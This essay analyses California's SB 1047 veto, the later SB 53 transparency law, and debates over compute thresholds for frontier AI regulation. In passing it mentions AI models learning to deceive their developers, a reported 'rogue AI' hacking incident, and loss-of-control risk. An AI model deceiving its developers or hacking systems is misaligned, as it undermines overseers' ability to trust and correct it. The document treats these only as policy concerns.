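None of this reporting shows that Newsom or his staff read or used a newsletter. Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, came closest to claiming this in a post that Mowshowitz quoted. Hammond complained that Newsom now wanted a law covering AI models of every size, and wrote, "This is what 'safety isn't a model property' gets you." He was alluding to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI Snake Oil*. He was criticizing what their idea could lead to, and he gave no evidence that Newsom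 had read it.

Ng's account of the campaign also suggests that influence came from sources other than newsletters. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (Ng, 2024), his letter to readers after the veto, thanked investors, researchers and organizers, and credited Li and Stanford HAI with having "connected with politicians". It did not name Ball, Narayanan or Kapoor, though Ng added that there were many others he could not list. Ng had criticized the bill in July at an event where startup founders questioned Wiener.

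The filmmaker said that talking points that began with Andreessen Horowitz appeared to pass to Li, then to members of Congress and finally to Pelosi. The later steps are plausible, since Pelosi cited Li by name. The first step is less certain, because Li had already criticized the size threshold in front of Newsom in May, more than two months before Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Wiener. The firm may have been lobbying privately by then, but the order of the published documents does not show that Li got her argument from it.

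### Theories about his motive

Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's complaint that the bill was too narrow. He suggested that Newsom may instead have feared for the industry, given in to its lobbying, or done what he thought would help him run for president, and that any of these might be partly true. He accepted that Newsom might sincerely have thought the bill harmful. He also mentioned speculation that powerful people did not want Wiener to have a major success, but wrote, "We can't know."

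Mowshowitz thought Newsom had used a familiar political tactic, reversing a concern he had stressed earlier. By Mowshowitz's account, Newsom first worried about a chilling effect on "the little guy", then complained that the bill exempted the little guy. That is slightly unfair to Newsom, whose quoted remark was about the open-source community. Meta, one of the world's largest companies, was a leading developer of open-weight models and had much to lose from the bill.

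Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI, wrote in a post Mowshowitz quoted that Newsom was "in the pocket of lobbyists" and would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill too. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, argued that Newsom had decided he couldn't risk alienating wealthy donors while considering a presidential run. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) also attributed the veto to an industry pressure campaign, and stressed companies' fear of liability.

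These writers inferred Newsom's motive from his donors, his ambitions and the weakness of his stated reasons, and none claimed to have seen him make the decision. Their inference about small models is reasonable, but it does not establish what his actual reasons were.

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, relayed the account of anonymous people who had worked for the bill. They were well placed to know which opponents they had faced, but they were not in the governor's office, and they had just lost. Alexander put Conway first among the people Newsom owed favors, and reported that Conway had donated $200,000 to the campaign to keep Newsom in office. He wrote only that Conway "apparently" lobbied against the bill, and said he did not fully understand why Conway opposed it.

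Alexander also doubted that "a single person in the world" thought the bill failed because it neglected small models. The California Chamber of Commerce and its partners had made nearly that argument to Newsom on 6 September, so he did not have to invent it. But they probably did not want small models regulated either, so Alexander may be right about what people believed.

One of Alexander's sources read Newsom more generously, as saying that if OpenAI trains a model and another company adapts it for legal work, the second company should bear most of the responsibility for safety. Alexander replied that this would not help if the second user were a terrorist group, because it would be unlikely to obey California's rules.

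Senator Scott Wiener said in a statement from his office that he would have welcomed the criticisms earlier, which implies that the governor's office had not raised them. Wiener knew firsthand whether it had. He had an obvious interest in saying this, but Newsom's aides could easily have contradicted him if they had asked for such changes.

That same weekend, Newsom vetoed a bill requiring human operators in driverless trucks. Courthouse News' *California governor vetoes high-profile AI regulation bill* reports that he wrote that his office had offered "multiple rounds of suggested amendments" to that bill. He mentioned no such offer in the SB 1047 message, although his office had months to ask for the bill to cover dangerous small models. This is the strongest evidence against treating the omission of those models as his main reason for the veto.

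The same weekend, Newsom vetoed another of Wiener's bills, which would have required cars to warn speeding drivers. He did so partly because state rules would undermine the federal system, so he was willing to leave some subjects to Washington. His rejection of that approach in the SB 1047 message looks deliberate, since OpenAI, Lofgren and many others had argued for it to him.

The theory about ambition has some support. By March 2026 Newsom was weighing a presidential run, and he told Axios (2026) that he was not a "doomer" but believed in guardrails. It is less obvious that ambition favored a veto, since 62 percent of respondents supported SB 1047 and 25 percent opposed it in a poll whose wording Ball had helped write. But Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, told White and Korte that angering technology donors is "a scary thing" for someone planning a presidential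 campaign. Few voters were likely to choose a candidate because of this bill, but donors would remember it.

Newsom did not always side with the technology industry. In 2024 he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children despite opposition from Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members included Google, Meta and Amazon. His spokesman, Bob Salladay, rejected the idea that he had to be either a friend or an enemy of technology companies. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress told the Los Angeles Times that Newsom was mindful of the industry's importance to jobs and the state budget. Such a motive would be both sincere and political, because California depends heavily on income tax from wealthy technology workers and investors.

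Newsom could also have agreed with the arguments lobbyists gave him. Lobbyists often succeed by giving a politician arguments he finds convincing, and some of those arguments may have started with newsletter writers or academics. Lofgren, for instance, had cited Kapoor's research. Even if lobbying caused the veto, the critics' reasoning could have reached Newsom through lobbyists without his ever having heard of the critics.

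### How the critics received the veto

Ng told readers of *The Batch*, "We won!" He quoted Newsom's complaint about the missing empirical analysis and his praise for federal work on "demonstrable risks", and presented both as support for regulation based on "science, not science-fiction". He also called the veto a victory for open source, which Newsom's message did not mention. Ng did not discuss Newsom's worry about small models or mention that Newsom had accepted the need to act before a catastrophe.

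Strange Loop Canon welcomed the decision for a reason closer to Newsom's. The newsletter distinguished three dangers: a model that improves itself and kills everyone, an autonomous system that causes large-scale damage, and a person who uses AI to do something terrible. It found no evidence yet for the first two and argued that most regulation should target the third, as Newsom's other bills did. It said lawmakers would need forecasts as rigorous and specific as those in climate research to justify preventive rules for the first two. This resembles Newsom's demand for a trajectory analysis, but Strange Loop Canon made this version of the argument only after reading his message.

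Ball was more cautious. In Hyperdimensional, he called Newsom wise to veto a bill that was "biting off more than it could chew", since it combined liability, audits, customer checks, whistleblower rules and a public computing cluster. Newsom objected to which models the bill covered and what evidence it rested on, but he never argued that it addressed too many subjects.

Ball took Newsom at his word only about his intention to regulate AI further. Mowshowitz thought that Ball accepted Newsom's whole explanation, but Ball corrected him. Ball also suspected that Newsom had timed the veto to coincide with a San Francisco 49ers football game, when few people would notice.

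Ball worried about the use-based rules that Newsom seemed to favor. Such rules often apply to "high stakes" uses, and he argued that American policymakers tend to include almost everything valuable in that category. Official definitions of critical infrastructure, for example, include casinos and ballparks. Under such rules, businesses might have to file paperwork whenever they found a new use for AI. Ball proposed breaking SB 1047 into smaller parts and seeking agreement on audits, whistleblower protections or transparency.

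Ball and Mowshowitz, who had disagreed about the bill for months, both feared what Newsom might do next. Mowshowitz predicted that opponents who called for use-based regulation would regret it, because small companies and open-source developers would have to comply with it. Narayanan, Kapoor and Ng came closest to Newsom's reasoning on this point, while Ball, who had attacked the bill the longest, thought that reasoning was dangerous.

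### The market test

Mowshowitz also used share prices to test the claim that SB 1047 threatened the AI industry. On 17 September, after Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce, the odds that he would sign the bill fell from 46 to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket. If investors had expected the bill to do serious damage, the shares of companies such as Nvidia should have risen. Mowshowitz saw no substantial movement that day or on the Monday after the veto. He concluded that the bill could not have had a substantial effect on the AI industry as a whole.

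The test can rule out only a very large effect. Suppose investors thought that signing the bill would reduce Nvidia's value by 5 percent. A drop of 26 percentage points in the odds of signing should then have raised the share price by 0.26 × 5, or 1.3 percent, less than many of its ordinary daily moves in 2024. If investors had expected a 20 percent loss, the price should have risen by about 5 percent, which would have been easier to see. If the odds were still near 20 percent when Newsom vetoed the bill, the veto should have moved prices even less than the earlier drop did.

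Mowshowitz acknowledged other difficulties. Damage to quartz mines in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply the semiconductor industry, may have affected prices on the Monday after the veto. Google and Microsoft might have gained from some effects of the bill and lost from others. Ball thought that the betting market was unreliable, perhaps because too few people traded on it, and that the veto had been obvious since Dreamforce. But that would not explain why shares did not rise on the day of Dreamforce.

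The test also measures poorly the harms that worried Newsom, because startups and volunteer open-source projects have no publicly traded shares and he was concerned about the combined effect of several bills over years. Even a perfect test would show only whether his fear for innovation was justified, and he could have been right without being sincere.

### The missing records

Internal records could show much more about Newsom's reasons. Drafts of the message would show when the sentence about small models appeared, and perhaps who added it. Staff analyses of the bill might cite the letters or articles behind each objection. Calendars and call logs would show who spoke to Newsom in the last days before the veto, which matters if the last caller could have decided the outcome. None of these records appears to be public, and none of the published accounts cites one.

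Reporters learned more about contacts with the governor's office before the driverless truck veto than before the SB 1047 veto. The Lever's *Lobbyists Push Self-Driving Trucks Law Through California, No Safety Operators Required* found that companies with an interest in autonomous vehicles had spent at least $250,000 on lobbying and taken two senior Newsom aides to dinner. Comparable details about SB 1047 would show who had access to his office, but tracing an argument from a newsletter to the veto message would require a draft or staff analysis that cited the newsletter.

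## What Newsom signed a year later

On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, another of Wiener's bills. It applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. His signature is hard to reconcile with his best-known objection to SB 1047, that covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. It fits better with his demand for evidence, because by then he had received the expert report he requested on the day of the veto.

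### The advisers' report

Li, Chayes and Cuéllar led the working group, which released a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no position on any bill. It covered frontier models, which the group understood to be what Newsom had asked for, and left out rules for particular uses of AI. Yet Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring how people use AI. The list of experts who reviewed the draft includes Narayanan, so at least one newsletter critic had a documented part in the work that followed the veto.

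Newsom's office described the group's task as a "science-based trajectory analysis", nearly the phrase from the veto message. Drawing on an international scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the group reported that experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that there was partial evidence for all three. It did not predict which would happen. The argument that SB 1047 should have waited until someone established where AI was heading would therefore apply to SB 53 too.

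Bommasani and colleagues argued that policymakers can rely on modeling, historical comparisons and adversarial testing as well as on harms that have already occurred, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. This standard of evidence is much lower than that of Ball, who had wanted policy to react to known facts.

They also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in one comparison. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed Google's early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. The last two findings came from reports the developers had published, which no California law required at the time. Bommasani and colleagues still considered the evidence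 on AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control inconclusive.

They described a dilemma about waiting for proof. Early rules may turn out to be useless, but by the time strong evidence arrives it may be too late to act. One of their examples was the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988. Within a day it compromised 5 to 10 percent of all computers on the internet. Researchers had warned about weak security for years, but the insecure design was already hard to change. Another example was the British government's Stern Review, which put the cost of reducing greenhouse gas emissions at about 1 percent of global output a year and the cost of inaction at 5 to 20 percent. The climate comparison is weaker because nobody has a model of AI progress as reliable as the physics of warming. Narayanan and Kapoor had made much the same objection to forecasts of extinction.

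The group proposed addressing the dilemma with laws that produce evidence. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers had average transparency scores of 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for efforts to reduce risk and 15 percent for their models' effects on society. Bommasani and colleagues recommended disclosure, whistleblower protection, reporting of harmful incidents and outside assessment. They thought disclosure alone would not be enough, because tobacco companies had misled the public for years about risks that independent research had already documented.

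They partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. They wrote that lawmakers should not base thresholds on training compute alone, because it predicts risk poorly, doesn't account for how widely people use a model, and becomes outdated as training methods improve. But developers can estimate compute before training begins, and outsiders may be able to check it. They concluded that it may work best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve closer scrutiny. SB 1047 had used it in roughly this way, as Mowshowitz had argued in the bill's defense.

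### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

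A large developer must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The developer must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

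Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large developers. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. SB 1047's maximum was at least ten times as high, but it applied only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while a missing document is enough for a penalty under SB 53.

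SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models or require developers to take reasonable care, undergo audits, check customers or be able to shut a model down. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had earlier amended it to make developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the final law omits that requirement too. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, so the law makes voluntary promises enforceable. However, it sets no minimum standard for those promises, and a developer can weaken them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, says each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

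Legislators had considered a stricter version. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists changes made to satisfy opponents. These changes removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also reported that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it.

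SB 53 improves only partly on SB 1047's process for keeping its definitions current. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. It can propose a different revenue figure or an alternative to the compute test, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency adjust only the compute thresholds. But that agency could have made the changes itself, while SB 53 leaves any change to the Legislature. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft of SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer.

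Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called the advisers' report "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively". He did not mention SB 1047, his veto or the danger from smaller models. He wrote that the law would give Californians "greater confidence" that companies develop frontier AI responsibly, though a year earlier he had worried that a law with similar coverage would make the public too confident.

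### How far SB 53 meets Newsom's objections

| Newsom's objection to SB 1047 | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Did SB 53 meet the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Regulate by actual risk, not cost or computation | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
| 2. Covering only the largest models could give a false sense of security | Covered only the largest models | Covers only the largest models | No |
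| 3. Smaller, specialized models may be as dangerous | Mostly left them out | Leaves them out, but says later laws may be needed for smaller developers | No, though it acknowledges part of the problem |
| 4. The bill might curtail innovation | Duty of reasonable care, release ban, audits, larger penalties | Mainly disclosure, with penalties of up to $1 million | Largely |
| 5. The bill ignores the setting and use of AI | Main duties did not depend on use | Developers must state intended uses, but their duties do not depend on them | Barely |
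| 6. Strict standards apply even to basic functions | Same standard whatever the model did | Same, but the standard is much lighter | Partly |
| 7. Rules must keep pace with technology | An agency could change the operation counts | A department recommends changes to any definition and the Legislature decides | Partly |
| 8. Rules need an empirical analysis | Short findings without data | Based on the advisers' report | Yes, though the report predicted no trajectory |

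SB 53 does the least to address the objections that made the veto message distinctive. It is even narrower than SB 1047 in one respect, because it applies only to models designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. Newsom had warned about "smaller, specialized models", but SB 53 excludes specialized models of any size.

The differences between the two bills also suggest that Newsom objected to liability and the burden on developers, as most of the industry letters did, although he never wrote down those objections. SB 53 drops SB 1047's heaviest duties, none of which he had specifically criticized, but keeps the compute threshold he had criticized.

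Newsom did not write SB 53, so he may have accepted a threshold he disliked. But his office had more influence on this bill than it seems to have used in 2024, when Wiener complained that the governor's criticisms came too late to act on. In Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation". If Newsom had still considered the neglect of small models a fatal flaw, his staff could have asked for a change.

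Parts of SB 53 lend Newsom some support. In the bill's findings, the Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. SB 53 also has no $100 million floor on computing costs, so it covers, at least lightly, models that exceed 10^26 operations but would have cost too little to fall under SB 1047. It does not cover models trained with far less computation.

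By 2025, the evidence of danger was also stronger, and federal rules were less likely because the Trump administration had rescinded President Biden's order on AI standards that January (Hoover Institution, 2026). Newsom had said in the veto message that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. He could therefore have sincerely disliked the size threshold in both years and decided in 2025 that an imperfect law was better than none. If so, the threshold was a drawback he could weigh against other considerations, not a sufficient reason for a veto.

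Newsom was not simply obeying the industry when he signed the bill, either. The committee's September analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress as opponents, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet as opposed unless the bill was amended further, though it notes that some groups might not have updated their positions after the latest changes. Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber had told Newsom in 2024 that it was open to a new bill the following year. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that AI companies opposed even this more modest bill because they saw it as a first step toward heavier regulation.

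### Disclosure and the size threshold

Newsom could also have thought that a size threshold was too crude for SB 1047 but good enough for SB 53, because mistakes matter less in a disclosure law. If a large model turns out to be harmless, its developer has mostly wasted some time on paperwork under SB 53, and Bommasani and colleagues note that companies already produce much of the required information for their own use. SB 1047 would also have required the developer to pay for yearly audits and build in a way to shut the model down.

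The opposite mistake, missing a dangerous small model, is also less serious if a law is meant mainly to inform legislators. New capabilities often appear first in the largest models and reach cheaper ones later, so legislators can learn from the biggest developers' reports what smaller models may soon be able to do. The findings in SB 53 describe this purpose, saying that legislation needs to "track the frontier" of AI research. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* similarly argues that disclosure could help policymakers decide whether further regulation is warranted.

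This is the most charitable way to reconcile the two decisions, but Newsom did not offer it in either message. If he had held this view in 2024, he could have asked Wiener to keep the publication requirements and drop the rest.

SB 53 also does not address Newsom's worry about false security, which may apply more strongly to a disclosure law. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* argues that SB 53 asks companies to describe their precautions without proving that they work. It says the same approach would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but "would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight". The essay exaggerates the contrast with SB 1047, which it says banned models that failed "defined safety tests". Developers would have chosen their own tests under SB 1047, but that bill would have forbidden dangerous releases, which SB 53 does not.

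### What Ball had said he could accept

Ball had opposed SB 1047 but supported some of its ideas. On the Lawfare podcast after the veto, he called transparency about safety plans "just a good idea in general for the industry". Two weeks after the veto, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed with him about the bill, published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) in TIME. The article proposed four measures that governments could require or companies could adopt voluntarily.

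Of the three forms of disclosure Ball and Kokotajlo proposed, SB 53 comes closest to the first, in which developers publish their reasoning for claiming that a model is safe, with redactions and without needing a regulator's approval. It does not require the other two. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted companies to tell the public when they first observed a major new capability, even in an unreleased model. SB 53 instead has large developers send summaries of internal risks to the state in confidence. Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted each company to publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, but on this point SB 53 requires developers to state only a model's intended uses.

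Their fourth measure was whistleblower protection. They called the version in SB 1047 "reasonably close to the ideal" and suggested starting from it. The protections Newsom signed in SB 53 are weaker than this public recommendation from a leading critic of SB 1047. The new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from them. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) criticized these late amendments in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

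Ball later developed an alternative to the size threshold with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposed regulating the companies that build the most powerful AI, such as those spending over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that a company's spending changes less quickly than its training methods, and that many dangers do not come from any single model. For example, a company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

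They had little faith in the use-based rules that Newsom seemed to prefer. If a model learns during training to deceive people, the customer who later uses it can hardly detect or correct the problem. Use-based rules can also be very broad. A Texas bill on high-risk uses of AI could have required a small business to write an impact assessment before posting a job ad on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw it.

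SB 53 resembles a compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan described, a law covering any company that has trained a model with over 10^26 operations and spends more than a set amount each year. They thought that starting from a model but regulating the whole company could be "a sensible, intermediate step". SB 53 uses revenue instead of spending, so a company that spends billions on AI but sells little would escape the heavier duties. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against generic tests of company size for a related reason, noting that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built hugely influential models despite being small.

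Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledged that their approach might miss dangerous models well behind the frontier, and wrote that they did not have "any very good answer" to that problem. They still wanted special rules for the largest developers. Newsom had treated a similar gap as a reason to veto SB 1047, but by signing SB 53 he in effect accepted their position. Nothing shows that he or Wiener got the idea from them. They did thank Cuéllar, one of Newsom's advisers, for comments on their paper, but this documents Ball's contact with him only after the veto.

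### From disclosure to mandatory checks

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, except for some provisions that begin in 2027, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. President Trump issued an order in December 2025 seeking to override state AI rules.

In September 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident probably explains the gap. An incident has to cause death, injury or catastrophic damage, except when a model deceives its own developers. Legislators narrowed the definition in 2025 so that some kinds of incident counted only if they caused actual harm.

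Newsom moved toward stricter rules that same month. On 18 September, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports, he ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside AI companies, kill switches and broader incident reporting. In November, his office announced the next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Governor of California, 2026). Cuéllar was still involved, co-writing the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which argued that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 would affect AI governance throughout the United States and abroad.

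The bill that Newsom vetoed had included both outside audits and the ability to shut models down. He had not criticized either in his veto message, so he did not contradict himself by considering them in 2026. He may have wanted rules to become stricter as evidence accumulated, or he may have found strict rules politically easier to support once AI systems had begun to cause public incidents. None of the subjects Moses lists would extend the law to smaller models.

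## Whether the evidence supports the message's objections

Whether Newsom took his objections from critics doesn't determine whether they were right. Later evidence supports part of his complaint about size, because some of the leading general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 fell below SB 1047's threshold. It gives less support to his warning about smaller, specialized models, and his prediction of false security depends heavily on that warning. He was right that the bill lacked an empirical analysis, but the analysis he wanted would probably have settled little in 2024.

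### Why lawmakers counted computation

Legislators wanted to identify dangerous models early, before anyone could test them. Training compute could substitute for testing because of scaling laws, which *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes as one of the most important empirical findings in the field. Under these laws, a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls along a predictable curve as developers use more parameters, data and computation.

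In its simplest form the curve is L = aC^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the computation, and researchers estimate the constants a and b from past training runs. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 11 percent, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Inferring danger from the loss takes two more steps, each less certain than the one before: a model with a lower loss is usually more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm.

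*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also gives practical reasons for using compute. Compute is easy to estimate in advance, easy for outsiders to check, and hard to cheat on, because cutting it usually produces a weaker model. A high threshold also spares small companies. By the paper's figures, an Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, so reaching 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of those chips a year.

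California still values these properties. When the Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, it must aim for ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Newsom's preferred criterion, a system's actual risk, has none of these advantages until someone tests the system.

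Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, criticized compute thresholds in July 2024, two months before the veto. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked what thresholds were for. They wanted regulators to use compute only as a first filter to find models for closer scrutiny, and to choose safeguards based on test results. They admitted that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks.

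This reply deals well with harmless models above the threshold, which testing can clear with some time and money, but it does much less about dangerous models below it, which the law never requires anyone to test. The threshold is therefore a useful filter only if few dangerous models fall below it.

### Leading models below the line

Within months of the veto, capable models were falling below SB 1047's thresholds. Willison (2025) reported in March that, according to Anthropic, its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It would have met neither the bill's compute threshold nor its cost threshold, though Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger.

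In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* showing that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. Radar Digital reported the disclosure in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

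"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and one commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. But SB 1047 attached its main duties to each covered model, so a company's other models could have avoided those duties even if its largest did not.

Kaplan attributed the low figures to better training methods. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers, has also weakened the link between loss and capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss before this stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a larger example from OpenAI: GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149, and much of the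 gain came from reinforcement learning.

These comparisons show that loss is a poor guide to capability. They don't quite show that training compute is a poor guide too, because a full count of compute would include reinforcement learning. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence against the 10^26 threshold because, according to the LessWrong thread, its figures include reinforcement learning.

Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only the main training run, since fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total compute. They also cited estimates that improvements made after training could raise performance as much as a five- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By those estimates, a model trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, might perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

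Developers can also get around a small model's limits through distillation, which means training it on a larger model's output. The small model can acquire comparable abilities with much less computation.

A training threshold also does not count the computation a model uses while answering. Models such as OpenAI's o1, which Ball cited after the veto, use extra computation at that stage, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it. The gains have limits, though, and a model at the level of GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times as much computation per answer.

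Counting this computation would make the threshold depend partly on how people use a model. The same model could be much more dangerous when used by someone who can afford to run it for days on one problem. This lends some support to Newsom's preference for use-based rules, although he did not make this argument.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster each year. Regulators might then spend much of their time on models that had become ordinary. The projection may be too high if other developers have also used less computation than outsiders assumed. Still, a single threshold can include large models that no longer matter much and miss smaller ones that do, as the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition had told Newsom.

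According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded from the company's figures that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models. He also said the threshold had excluded from regulation an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. If this was the hacking incident that Wiener regretted leaving out of SB 53, the law's size threshold may have contributed to the omission as much as its narrow definition of an incident.

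Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a cutoff at that level could burden smaller companies and help their richer competitors, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Ball and Li had raised similar worries in 2024. McCandlish described the lower threshold as applying only to large developers, which would avoid much of the problem.

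### Three hypothetical models

The effect of Wiener's June 2024 amendment is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $50 million in 2026, and that developers train three models that year:

- Model A is a very large general-purpose model.
- Model B is an efficient general-purpose model that performs as well on standard tests as a 2024 model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations.
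- Model C is a specialized biology model that does badly on general tests.

| Model | Operations | Computing cost | February 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^26 | $200 million | Covered | Covered |
| B | 6 × 10^25 | $30 million | Covered because of its performance | Not covered |
| C | 10^24 | $500,000 | Not covered | Not covered |

Newsom's objection is strongest for Model B. It can do what the bill's drafters feared a large model might do, but the final text does not cover it. Even if the developer doubled the model's computation to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the cost would be only $60 million and the bill would still not cover it. Neither version of the bill covers Model C.

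Resetting the threshold, a state power that supporters could cite in reply, would not have brought Model B or C under the bill in this example. The $100 million minimum buys 2 × 10^26 operations here, so both models would fall below that minimum even if the state lowered the operation count to 10^25, or to zero.

However, there were better ways to adjust the line. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can update the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, and add new benchmarks, without the full Parliament's approval. A Michigan bill described in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* has no compute threshold and would instead cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. This would include Model B if its developer were large enough, but not Model C. Newsom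 had found a real defect in SB 1047, but Wiener could have fixed most of it with an amendment.

### Smaller, specialized models

Anthropic's disclosure provides little evidence about the smaller, specialized models Newsom warned about. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations is small only compared with the bill's threshold, and very few organizations could afford to train one.

The improvements that let leading developers stay under 10^26 operations may help much smaller models less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new training methods help little in small training runs and more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. Where progress follows this pattern, small models fall further behind large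 ones that use the same methods.

Fine-tuning and distillation work in the opposite direction, because they let someone make a specialized model cheaply from a powerful general one. Newsom overlooked that SB 1047 partly addressed this problem by holding the original developer responsible for lightly fine-tuned copies of a covered model. The bill did not address specialized versions of models that were already below its coverage threshold, or specialized models trained from scratch.

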